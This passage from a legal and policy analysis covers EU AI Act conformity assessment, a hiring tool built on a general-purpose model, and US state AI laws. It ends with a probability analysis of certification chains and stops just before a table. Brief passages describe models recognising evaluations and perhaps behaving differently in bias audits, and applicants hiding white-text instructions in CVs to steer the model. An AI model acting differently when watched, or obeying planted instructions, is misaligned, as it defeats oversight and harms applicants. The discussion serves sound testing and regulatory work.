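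The gap is probably narrow, because a program sold unchanged to many hospitals is not custom-made. The gap could grow if developers begin to tailor models to individual patients. The 2026 changes to the classification rules did not close it. One change further reduces the number of high-risk systems by disregarding outside assessments that a product needs only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

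Custom-made devices are an extreme case of a wider problem. Product laws classify products by the dangers lawmakers had in mind, and adding AI can make a previously harmless product dangerous without moving it to a stricter class. Some laws address this. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, for example, requires an outside assessment for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most other product laws have no comparable rule.

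### Replacing AI duties with product law

Article 2(13), also added in 2026, allows a further kind of transfer. If a Section A product law gives at least equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the corresponding duties under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts that specify the AI systems and duties concerned and the conditions for each limit. The power covers most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, as well as providers' duties such as quality management. A limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall protection. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months.

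If the Commission removes a duty for a whole group of products, their assessors have nothing left to check on that point. This goes further than the CRA route to deemed compliance, which leaves the requirement in place. An inspector who thought the Commission was wrong to treat the rules as equivalent would have to rely on the product law or on a condition in the delegated act.

Where the device regulations and the AI Act have equivalent requirements, accepting compliance with one for the other should save work without reducing protection. Quality management is a good candidate, because device makers already run systems that a notified body audits, and a second set of procedures for the same staff would mostly add paperwork. Team-NB considers the existing requirements for medical AI robust, but it expects the AI Act to add substantial ones, and lists fundamental rights, human oversight and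 logging among the points needing more attention. The device regulations are a less obvious substitute on those points.

The product law also has to protect "health, safety or fundamental rights" as well as the AI Act duty does, and the "or" could lead someone to compare safety alone. Suppose the fracture program misses more fractures in one ethnic group because its training data contained few X-rays from that group. A device rule on average accuracy might look equivalent for safety but fail to address the discrimination. The condition on overall protection should stop the Commission from limiting the AI Act duty on that basis, provided that it compares the duties in enough detail. Recital 37 is a reason for caution, because it states that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". If that is right, there should be few duties for the Commission to remove.

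The legislators moved the regulation of AI in machinery into product law by transferring the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Commission must add requirements for AI in machines to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, with a consistent level of protection. The pending proposal for medical devices would instead leave such requirements optional.

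Until there are standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, an AI system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements. Any mismatch between those standards and the machinery requirements should be small, since the machinery requirements have to reflect the AI Act requirements that the standards support.

The January 2028 deadline doesn't apply to a body that assesses only machinery, and such a body may never need an AI designation. This is because the Commission's instructions list the AI Act's rules for systems and providers but not Article 31 or the other rules on notified bodies, and Annex XIV has no code for machinery. For example, a factory robot might have a camera that stops the arm when a worker comes too close. Its manufacturer will have to meet requirements similar to those for the lift camera,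 but the Machinery Regulation's own rules will determine how competent its assessor must be.

### Who will do the work

Team-NB has argued since at least April 2025 that its members should be able to assess medical AI without a completely new designation. Its reasons are that they have assessed AI in medical devices for years, that states already supervise them, and that a separate procedure might take so long that few assessors would be ready. It wanted the authorities to extend the existing device codes for software to cover the AI Act's additional requirements, and complained that some participants in the discussions wanted to rule this out. RAPS reported that in October 2025 Team-NB also asked the Commission to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs, since they would have to employ more specialists.

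The association's members would save money with a lighter procedure, but its main point is sound. An assessor that has examined hundreds of files on diagnostic software probably understands the fracture program better than a new firm of AI specialists would. The argument is weaker for assessors of lifts or toys, who may have seen very little AI, yet Article 43(3) gives them the same power on the same conditions.

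The final law only partly follows Team-NB's position. It gives the device bodies the early power they wanted but also requires them to apply for full designation. After Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendments in May 2026, Team-NB wrote that new designations might be unavoidable. It also thought one extra year was too little, since almost two years that could have been used to set up national designation procedures had passed "largely unused".

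BSI (2026), another notified body, put more weight on the AI Act's requirements for assessors, arguing that the single application and the reuse of documents should not override them. (This BSI is a British-based certification group, not the German cybersecurity agency of the same name.) It pointed out that under the proposal, authorities would monitor compliance with Article 31, which leaves out the duty in Annex VII to carry out adequate tests where appropriate. A body can have the right staff and procedures on paper and still lack the data or equipment to test a neural network. Team-NB also worries that assessors may not be able to get enough good independent data for their own tests.

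Member states can't designate many AI assessors until they have authorities to do it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 member states had designated both their notifying authorities and their market surveillance authorities, 12 had done so in part and six had designated neither. These figures measure the states' preparations, not the number of AI assessors, and some states may have relied on existing product authorities without a formal decision. But Team-NB had warned a year earlier that bodies could not formally apply for designation until national laws were in place. For medical devices, rebuilding the pool of assessors took several years.

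A transitional rule will reduce the number of systems that need assessing in the first years. If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk AI system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without an AI assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for other buyers have no such deadline. The rule therefore gives the makers of the fracture program and the lift camera a reason to launch just before the August 2028 cutoff and then put off improving their networks.

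## A certified product built on a general-purpose AI model

The AI Act counts software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but the software can carry the CE marking even if no outside assessor has seen it. It may also depend on a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, which another company built and can change.

Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool to retail chains. The tool sends a job description and a batch of CVs to another company's model over the internet, along with instructions that the software company wrote. The model returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses much the same example. (CERRE is a think tank on regulation, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series.)

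The software company is the provider of a high-risk AI system and, from 2 December 2027, must meet all the requirements for such systems. The model maker has separate duties for the model. Meeting them does not legally count as meeting any of the tool's requirements, so compliance does not formally transfer as it does from a CRA declaration. But the model does most of the judging, and the software company can't vouch for the tool without relying on the model maker's work.

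### What the model maker has to pass on

Article 53 of the Act requires model makers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The minimum list, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, and where its training data came from, but not test results. The model maker must document test results only for regulators that ask, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The company that has to sign for the hiring tool may therefore not see those results, even though a regulator can.

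The software company could argue that it needs some of the results to understand the model's limitations. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion paper from CERRE, notes that suppliers may regard performance data as sensitive.

Article 25(4) gives the company a better claim. The amended text, shown on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the company and the model's provider to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the inputs that Article 25(4) names and made breaches punishable by fines. The company could use this rule to ask how the model treats applicants from different groups. The information it gets will depend on the negotiation, in which a small software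 firm may have little bargaining power.

The company may not have a contract with the model maker, since many businesses reach a model through a cloud service. Schnurr makes the practical proposal that information should then pass along the existing contracts, from the model maker to the cloud company to the tool's provider. He also recommends that Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers with a direct contract about the high-risk system. In this case, the model maker would have no duty under that article to the company that most needs its results.

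Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed the model for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Article 25(4) has no such exception, but Article 25(2) already has one for cases where someone turns a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one. The chatbot's provider normally has to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that the chatbot was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

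If the company instead downloads an open model, it can test the model on its own computers without limit. But Article 53 exempts the makers of open models from the documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement between the maker and the company, because its exception for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. The maker of a model that anyone can download is unlikely to sign an agreement with every company that uses it in a hiring tool.

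### What the company can test and what it declares

The software company can test what goes into the model and what comes out. For example, it could take a thousand CVs, change only the names and check whether the rankings change. It would need to repeat each ranking many times because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, the same model can give different answers to the same input. They also warn that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Good results on applications for shop work may therefore be a poor guide to results on applications for management jobs.

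Tests for ethnic bias are harder to arrange. The Act lets providers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and only if no other party gets access to the sensitive data. Even if the company keeps its records of applicants' ethnicity private and sends the model only the CVs, a CV can reveal a person's ethnicity or disability. Invented CVs avoid this problem, but a model may be more likely to detect that they are a test.

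The company also cannot check whether the tool rejected the right applicants. It can check whether the tool reads a CV correctly, but nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

Hiring tools go through internal control, under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 43* page. *Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company to verify that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows compliance with the high-risk requirements, and that the design process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. The company then signs a declaration of conformity for the whole tool, including the parts of the model's behaviour it could not examine. Article 15 also requires the company to state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it must first decide what accuracy means in hiring.

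Under the Act, a lack of harmonised standards is a reason to have a notified body assess a biometric system, but it does not change who assesses a hiring tool. The Commission could adopt a delegated act requiring outside assessment of hiring tools, but it would have to consider the capacity of notified bodies, which is already short.

A retailer might also let its staff put CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a hiring tool. CERRE finds it unclear whether the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if staff use the chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still do the ranking themselves. If the threshold for becoming a provider is low, many employers will cross it without noticing. If it is high, the same model can do much of the hiring tool's work without a conformity assessment.

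### The code of practice

Model makers can show that they meet their own duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. In recital 41 of the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council say that such codes have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Until a harmonised standard for models is published, makers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission assessed this one as adequate in August 2025. A maker that follows neither such a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

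This may feel much like a presumption to a model maker, because the maker does not have to defend a method of its own. Legally, though, a regulator with doubts has no presumption to rebut and can immediately ask the maker for more evidence.

"Adequate" means that the code's text covers the model makers' duties. It does not mean that any particular model is safe, and those duties do not include ranking job applicants fairly. If the software company writes in its file that the model maker has signed the code, that adds very little evidence about the hiring tool, but a retailer could easily read more into it.

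The code also contains something like the American predicate. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, normally calls for independent outside evaluation. A maker can skip that evaluation for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The maker must also find no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the code's full process, unless it was on the market before the code appeared.

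That last condition should prevent the decades-long chains seen in the 510(k) route, and it makes sense not to repeat every test for a minor update. But the comparison relies on quick benchmarks to reveal differences, and a maker that looks less closely will know of fewer of them.

### How much the tests can bear

The code's benchmarks and the software company's own tests both depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so.

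A hiring tool might therefore treat applicants more evenly in a bias audit than in ordinary use. The company can reduce this risk by testing the tool with the exact prompts its customers will use and without mentioning an audit.

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can get a misleading score. According to Bisconti and Galisai, models can often score well on benchmarks by matching surface patterns, without an ability that carries over to new cases, and whether a generative model behaves harmfully can depend on its prompts and tools. They regard single scores as fragile and call for families of tests, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail. For the hiring tool, the company could vary the layout of the CVs, the wording of the job description and the order of the applicants, as well as the names.

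A benchmark also can't show which of two models is more capable once both pass nearly every item, and this weakens comparisons like the code's. This problem matters less for the hiring tool, because reading CVs is not at the limit of what models can do.

Tests are still useful, but bad results are stronger evidence than good ones. If the tool ranks women lower in a test, it will probably do so in use. If it treats everyone equally, the company has learned only how that version of the model handles the CVs and prompts it tested.

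### Standards for the process

Harmonised standards could tell the company which tests to run. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list seven main drafts for the AI Act. They cover quality management, risk management, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data sets, bias, and a group of subjects that includes logging and human oversight. In early 2026 only the quality management draft had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The Official Journal could not yet cite any of them, so none gave a presumption of conformity. (Neither does ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI.)

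CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote. In July, the EU cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The finished standards will probably contain few pass marks. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a general AI standard can't set them, because an error rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. It can prescribe processes, types of test and the form of the evidence, and leave the pass marks to sector standards. Nannini and colleagues list no draft standard for hiring.

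A bias standard might therefore require the company to compare rankings between groups and report the uncertainty, without setting a limit on the difference. The company would choose that limit itself, so it could follow every clause and gain a presumption of conformity for a tool that a provider with a stricter limit would not sell.

A process standard would still help, because providers would find it harder to skip the comparison altogether and an authority could read the files of ten hiring tools side by side. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that standards could require providers to supply a test environment where outsiders can rerun the tests. For a tool that reaches its model over the internet, this works only as long as the model maker keeps the same version available.

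### When the model changes

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The table applies this definition to the hiring tool, using changes that CERRE discusses.

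| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for promotions, and adds attendance records and video analysis | Probably: the purpose, data and functions are all new |
| The retailer uses a tool assessed for entry-level jobs for all its vacancies | Unclear: the task is the same, but the applicants differ |
| Someone retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Unclear: this is routine, but results may shift between groups |
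| The retailer changes the scoring weights or the cut-off in the settings | Unclear: it depends on which settings the assessment covered |
| The software company switches to a newer version of the model | Unclear: it depends on what the assessment planned for |

If the retailer makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's obligations. A personnel department that adds video analysis may not expect this.

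Switching to a newer model is probably the most common of these changes, and it can greatly alter the tool's accuracy. The Act has an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance. This exception fits a model switch poorly, because its recital, which DATUREX reproduces, describes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", not a company replacing one model with another. The same recital gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that can require a new assessment.

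But the general definition also excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the initial assessment. A careful company would list the tests that any new version of the model must pass before it goes into the tool, but a careless one could write that it will update the model from time to time and then claim that it had planned every later switch. Under internal control, no outsider reads the plan before the tool goes on sale.

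A broad plan lets the company avoid a new assessment, but the tool still has to meet the requirements. If a planned switch makes the tool discriminate, the tool breaks the law even though the switch was not a substantial modification.

The company may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example on past hiring decisions. Under the Commission's guidelines, this does not always create a new model with a new provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that when it does not, neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies who must ensure that the changes comply. The model maker's documentation could then still describe the original model, which the hiring tool no longer uses.

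A change to one AI system can also cause harm in another that nobody has changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate, but the second was validated on the old scores and may now perform worse, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

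The exemption for systems already on sale applies to hiring tools too, with a cutoff of 2 December 2027. A company could keep its old model to preserve the exemption, but only until the model maker retires that version.

### After the sale

The evidence for the hiring tool can go out of date even if the tool and the model stay the same. An applicant can hide instructions to the model in white text in a CV, where a recruiter won't see them. The company may have tested the tool against the tricks known at the time, but an attacker can now have another AI model try thousands of wordings until one works. AI agents can search ordinary software for weaknesses in a similar way. A declaration that was accurate in January could therefore be wrong by March.

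This is a strong argument against treating any security assessment as permanent. It is weaker against duties that continue after sale, such as the CRA's duty to repair vulnerabilities, although a repair process designed for human attackers may be too slow. The CRA also usually doesn't cover a hiring tool that runs on the company's servers and that customers use only by logging in.

The company could use AI agents too. If they attacked its tool continuously, they would find some weaknesses before anyone else did. But someone would still have to decide which findings were serious enough to stop sales, and a retailer can't easily work with a legal status that might change every day.

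The AI Act mainly addresses this by requiring every provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring tools. Bisconti and Galisai propose sorting the work into what a provider can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically and which changes require a formal reassessment. They also want logs to record the model version, so that an investigator can tell which version rejected a given applicant.

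The most useful check on the hiring tool, and one of the cheapest, is probably for the company to rerun its thousand CVs whenever the model changes, and at intervals in between, and compare the rankings with the previous ones. This would catch many harmful updates without a full reassessment.

However, monitoring in use shows retailers only how the people they hired turned out, not how the rejected applicants would have done. A tool that turns away good candidates could therefore look successful for years. A retailer willing to spend the time could reduce the problem by interviewing a few rejected applicants chosen at random.

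Some hiring tools are also becoming agents that schedule interviews and send rejection emails themselves. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Good logs would help people trace the drift, but someone also has to read them and know what the agent was supposed to do.

If applicants complain, a national authority will normally examine the tool. If the model maker had sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, would have been responsible for both the tool and the model. The national authority can still ask the model maker for its test results, but confidentiality rules may prevent it from showing them to the software company.

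## Voluntary AI frameworks that give a legal defence in the United States

The company behind the hiring tool may also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or follow the AI risk framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Neither gives it a presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act, because neither is a harmonised standard. But a 2024 Colorado law made following both documents part of a legal defence. Texas passed a looser version in 2025, and a California bill would have protected AI developers from injury claims if a private body had certified their product. Of the three, only the Texas defence was in force at the end of 2026.

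### What the two frameworks involve

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires them to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of their AI systems, audit themselves and correct what goes wrong. To certify a company, an outside body checks that it has this management system and uses it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, so a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. An auditor could confirm that the hiring company has a procedure for bias tests and keeps records of them without learning whether the tool ranks women lower. TÜV's approval of PIP's quality system had much the same limit.

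When Autischer and colleagues tested an AI system, they found problems that a review of documents could have missed. They rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive film installation, and assessed it with a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. At first the data contained too little information on race and age to judge whether the program treated different groups fairly. After the researchers changed the data and improved the program, a second assessment found that it met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the questionnaire's six subjects. However, the researchers were assessing their own work, and they conclude that the questionnaire can't replace harmonised standards.

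NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is looser than the ISO standard. It groups its advice under four headings: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out what the system is for and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). A 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile, applies this advice to systems that produce text or images. NIST does not certify anyone or set pass marks. Two companies could follow the framework in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool. That is acceptable in a guide meant to make people think about risk, but it makes compliance with the framework hard to prove in court.

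### Colorado: a defence that came and went

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave companies a defence if they met two conditions. A company had to discover and cure the violation itself, through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It could instead comply with another recognised framework that was at least as strict as the law, or with any framework that the state's attorney general designated.

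The company had to prove all this to the attorney general, but it did not need an outside auditor. An ISO certificate would have been convenient evidence, though the law did not require one. The defence applied only when the attorney general enforced this law, so the company could not have used it against a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

A defence like this makes sense because a company that looks for discrimination in its own tool creates evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to look. Colorado rewarded the company for looking, but only if it then fixed what it found, and the fix mattered more than the framework.

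The same law exempted AI systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved or cleared, which was much stronger protection than the defence for following a voluntary framework. A diagnostic program with a 510(k) clearance would therefore have been exempt from Colorado's rules on discrimination, although the FDA grants that clearance by comparing the program with an earlier device, not by assessing it for discrimination.

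On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 law, which was due to start on 30 June. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, concluded that the old law would never take effect. The repeal formally starts only on 1 January 2027, but according to another firm, Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general said he would not enforce the old law before then, and nobody else had the power to. The new law also starts on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

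The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no defence based on NIST or ISO, so an ISO certificate gives neither the maker of the hiring tool nor the employer any legal credit. The maker must tell employers about the tool's intended uses and known limitations. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, explain the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting someone, and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Complying with the new law is not a defence under other laws.

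Until this rule expires in 2030, a company can still repair a violation that the attorney general thinks can be cured, and it normally has 60 days to do so. This gives companies less incentive to look for problems themselves than the old defence did, because they can now wait for the attorney general to find them.

Some transfers from other laws also remain, and they vary a lot in strength. A lender that sends a customer the notice required by federal credit law does not need to send a second one, but only if the first notice also contains what Colorado requires. That condition is circular, like the one in Article 12 of the CRA, and it works well here because it saves a letter without weakening Colorado's requirements. Insurers face a looser condition, since they count as compliant in their insurance business if they are "subject to" Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms. Read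 literally, an insurer that breaks those rules still complies with the AI law, although the insurance regulator could act against it. Most of the law also does not apply to medical devices under FDA oversight, and this exemption does not mention clearance.

### Texas: a presumption for everyone

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its prohibitions are in the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), and most depend on intent. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group is not enough to show that intent. If the hiring tool ranks women lower by accident, its maker has probably not broken this law and needs no defence.

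The law presumes that a person used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", and the attorney general, who alone can sue under the law, would have to rebut that presumption. It applies to every company, whether or not the company follows a framework. It is unclear how much the presumption helps, because none of the chapter's prohibitions is worded as a duty to take reasonable care.

NIST's guidance appears in a separate, clumsily worded defence. A defendant cannot be found liable if it "discovers a violation" through one of several routes. These include feedback from others, adversarial testing and, if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework, an internal review. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with a framework as a safe harbour in itself. The wording better fits a narrower reading, in which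 following a framework only allows a company to rely on what its internal review found. A company that followed NIST's guidance but never noticed the violation would have a defence only on DLA Piper's reading.

The Texas defence is also looser than Colorado's was. Colorado required the company to discover the violation and cure it, but the Texas clause mentions only discovery. Read literally, the clause would let a company find a violation through testing, leave it uncured and still avoid liability. A court might well reject that reading. Companies have a separate incentive to cure violations, because the attorney general can't sue a company that does so within 60 days of a notice and documents how. A violation that can't be cured carries a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000.

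The statute does not specify who must prove the defence, but normally the defendant would have to. No outsider has to verify the company's compliance. The company would have to persuade a court that it had substantially complied with a document that sets no threshold for compliance. That would be difficult, and the attorney general would find it equally difficult to prove that the company had not complied.

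### California's SB 813

Colorado and Texas let a company vouch for itself. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have required a certificate from an outside body, but offered much stronger legal protection in return. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI products. The certificate would have been a complete defence against a claim for damages if a certified product injured someone or damaged property, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

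The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, strongly criticised the defence, noting that it would protect companies using a certified product as well as its developer. In its example, a company running self-driving cars notices serious safety problems in the certified software and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. Such a company would have a reason not to investigate, so that nobody could later show it had meant any harm. Colorado, by contrast, tried to give companies a reason to investigate.

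The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation but could not change its plan for assessing AI, and each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify.

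A coalition of advocacy groups warned that a developer would keep its legal protection while the attorney general was taking steps to remove the certifier's designation, and even after the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate.

Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies. They said that independent experts could update their standards more quickly, and that legal protection would give developers a reason to submit to them voluntarily. The committee agreed that independent evaluation was a strong policy aim, but suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive.

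I think the best objection came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people and so have an interest in keeping lawsuits possible.

They argued that courts can already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of care, so a rigorous certifier's work would help a developer without any special rule, and a lax certifier's work shouldn't help. The reply is that certainty would persuade developers to seek a certificate, but they can't know before a trial how much weight a court will give one.

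Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to build on established standards bodies such as ISO.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. Companies that only used the product lost their protection, and a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The change greatly weakened the protection, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have added fairly little.

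The successive summaries on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped even that. By June 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not master every field that uses AI. The Chamber also asked whether the standards might become "prerequisites for compliance under other statutory or regulatory regimes". This worry is reasonable because one sentence in a later law can give a voluntary standard legal force, as Article 42 of the EU AI Act did for voluntary cybersecurity certificates.

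Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version, which did not include the commission, on 9 September 2026. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", the new name for the certifiers. Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and the official summary mentions no legal protection for developers. A developer can still show a court a favourable assessment as evidence of care, which is roughly what the Consumer Attorneys had recommended.

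A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. The registry addresses a shortage of auditors. The Chamber and other trade groups, which opposed AB 1405, had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. A legal defence based on certificates from such a field would have protected developers before anyone knew how reliable the certificates were.

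### Verifiers in other states and in Congress

Other legislatures took up the idea in 2026. Virginia ordered a study of independent verifiers in April, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme in May. A draft bill in Ohio kept the legal reward by giving developers who complete the verification a rebuttable presumption in court. Citizen Portal reported that a witness at a hearing on the bill compared the verifiers to Underwriters Laboratories, a private firm whose safety mark many American buyers look for on electrical goods. She expected schools and health-care purchasers to be among the first to prefer verified AI. If she is right, developers may want verification even without the presumption. Unlike electrical goods, however, AI has few fixed standards to be tested against.

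In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make outside audits mandatory rather than voluntary. Developers of the largest models, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and would have to report material deviations from the law and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The attorney general could read the full report, and the public would get a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the governor signalled that he would sign it.

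A federal discussion draft from June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would likewise require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. A government centre would license the verifiers, read their results and discipline those that broke the rules. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from Representative Trahan's office, also includes licensed verifiers. Fathom welcomed that bill because verifiers would compete on their methods while the government held them all to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk.

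The California committee had feared competition between verifiers. Competition is more likely to produce better tests if the government regularly checks the verifiers' work and withdraws licences. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, as a way to make leniency less tempting. This resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment. Under the proposal, evaluators would also publish their reviews, including any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the risk.

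## How errors build up along a chain

Nobody has measured how often a chain of certificates ends in a wrong legal status. The American recall studies come closest, but they follow products under a single law. Basic probability can still show how doubts about separate steps combine and which matter most.

### Five links

Suppose the company that sells software to water utilities gets an EUCC certificate, cites it in its CRA declaration and relies on the declaration under the AI Act. For the software to deserve that last status, five things should be true:

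- The laboratory was right about the version it tested.
- The certificate covers what the CRA requires.
- The utility received the version that the laboratory tested.
- Meeting the CRA also protects this product against the attacks in Article 15.
- Neither the software nor the attackers' methods have changed since in a way that matters.

Suppose a chain has five links and each holds with a probability of 0.95, an invented figure. Among 100 products, each link then fails for five. The whole chain holds for 75 products if no product has more than one failure, and for 95 if all the failures fall on the same five products. The probability that the whole chain holds is therefore between 0.75 and 0.95. If the links fail independently, it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

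In general, if link *i* holds with probability p_i, then

1 − Σ(1 − p_i) ≤ P(every link holds) ≤ the smallest p_i

where Σ means the sum over all the links. (If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower bound is simply zero.) The legal status is the same at 0.75 as at 0.95.

The lower bound is also a theorem of logic. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to Suppes and, in its developed form, to the philosopher Ernest Adams. The upper bound limits only the probability that every link in the chain holds. The water software may be secure even if the laboratory made mistakes in its tests, so somebody with other evidence of its security can reasonably be more confident than 0.95.

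In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine show that if each premise has a doubt of 0.05 and the conclusion needs all of them, 20 premises are enough to remove any guarantee. Their remedy is redundancy. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, since one wrong answer could make that false, but "at least 600" could still be true despite several wrong answers.

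They also describe "deceptively deductive" reasoning, where the conclusion follows strictly from the premises but is probable only if errors are independent. A chain of legal provisions can look deductive in this way. For five links, assuming independence only raises the figure from 0.75 to 0.77, but the assumption matters much more when two certificates are supposed to support each other.

### A thousand products

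In a second invented example, 800 of 1,000 products comply with a requirement. Each assessor passes 95% of the products that comply and 30% of those that don't. The table shows how many products get legal status and how many of those don't comply.

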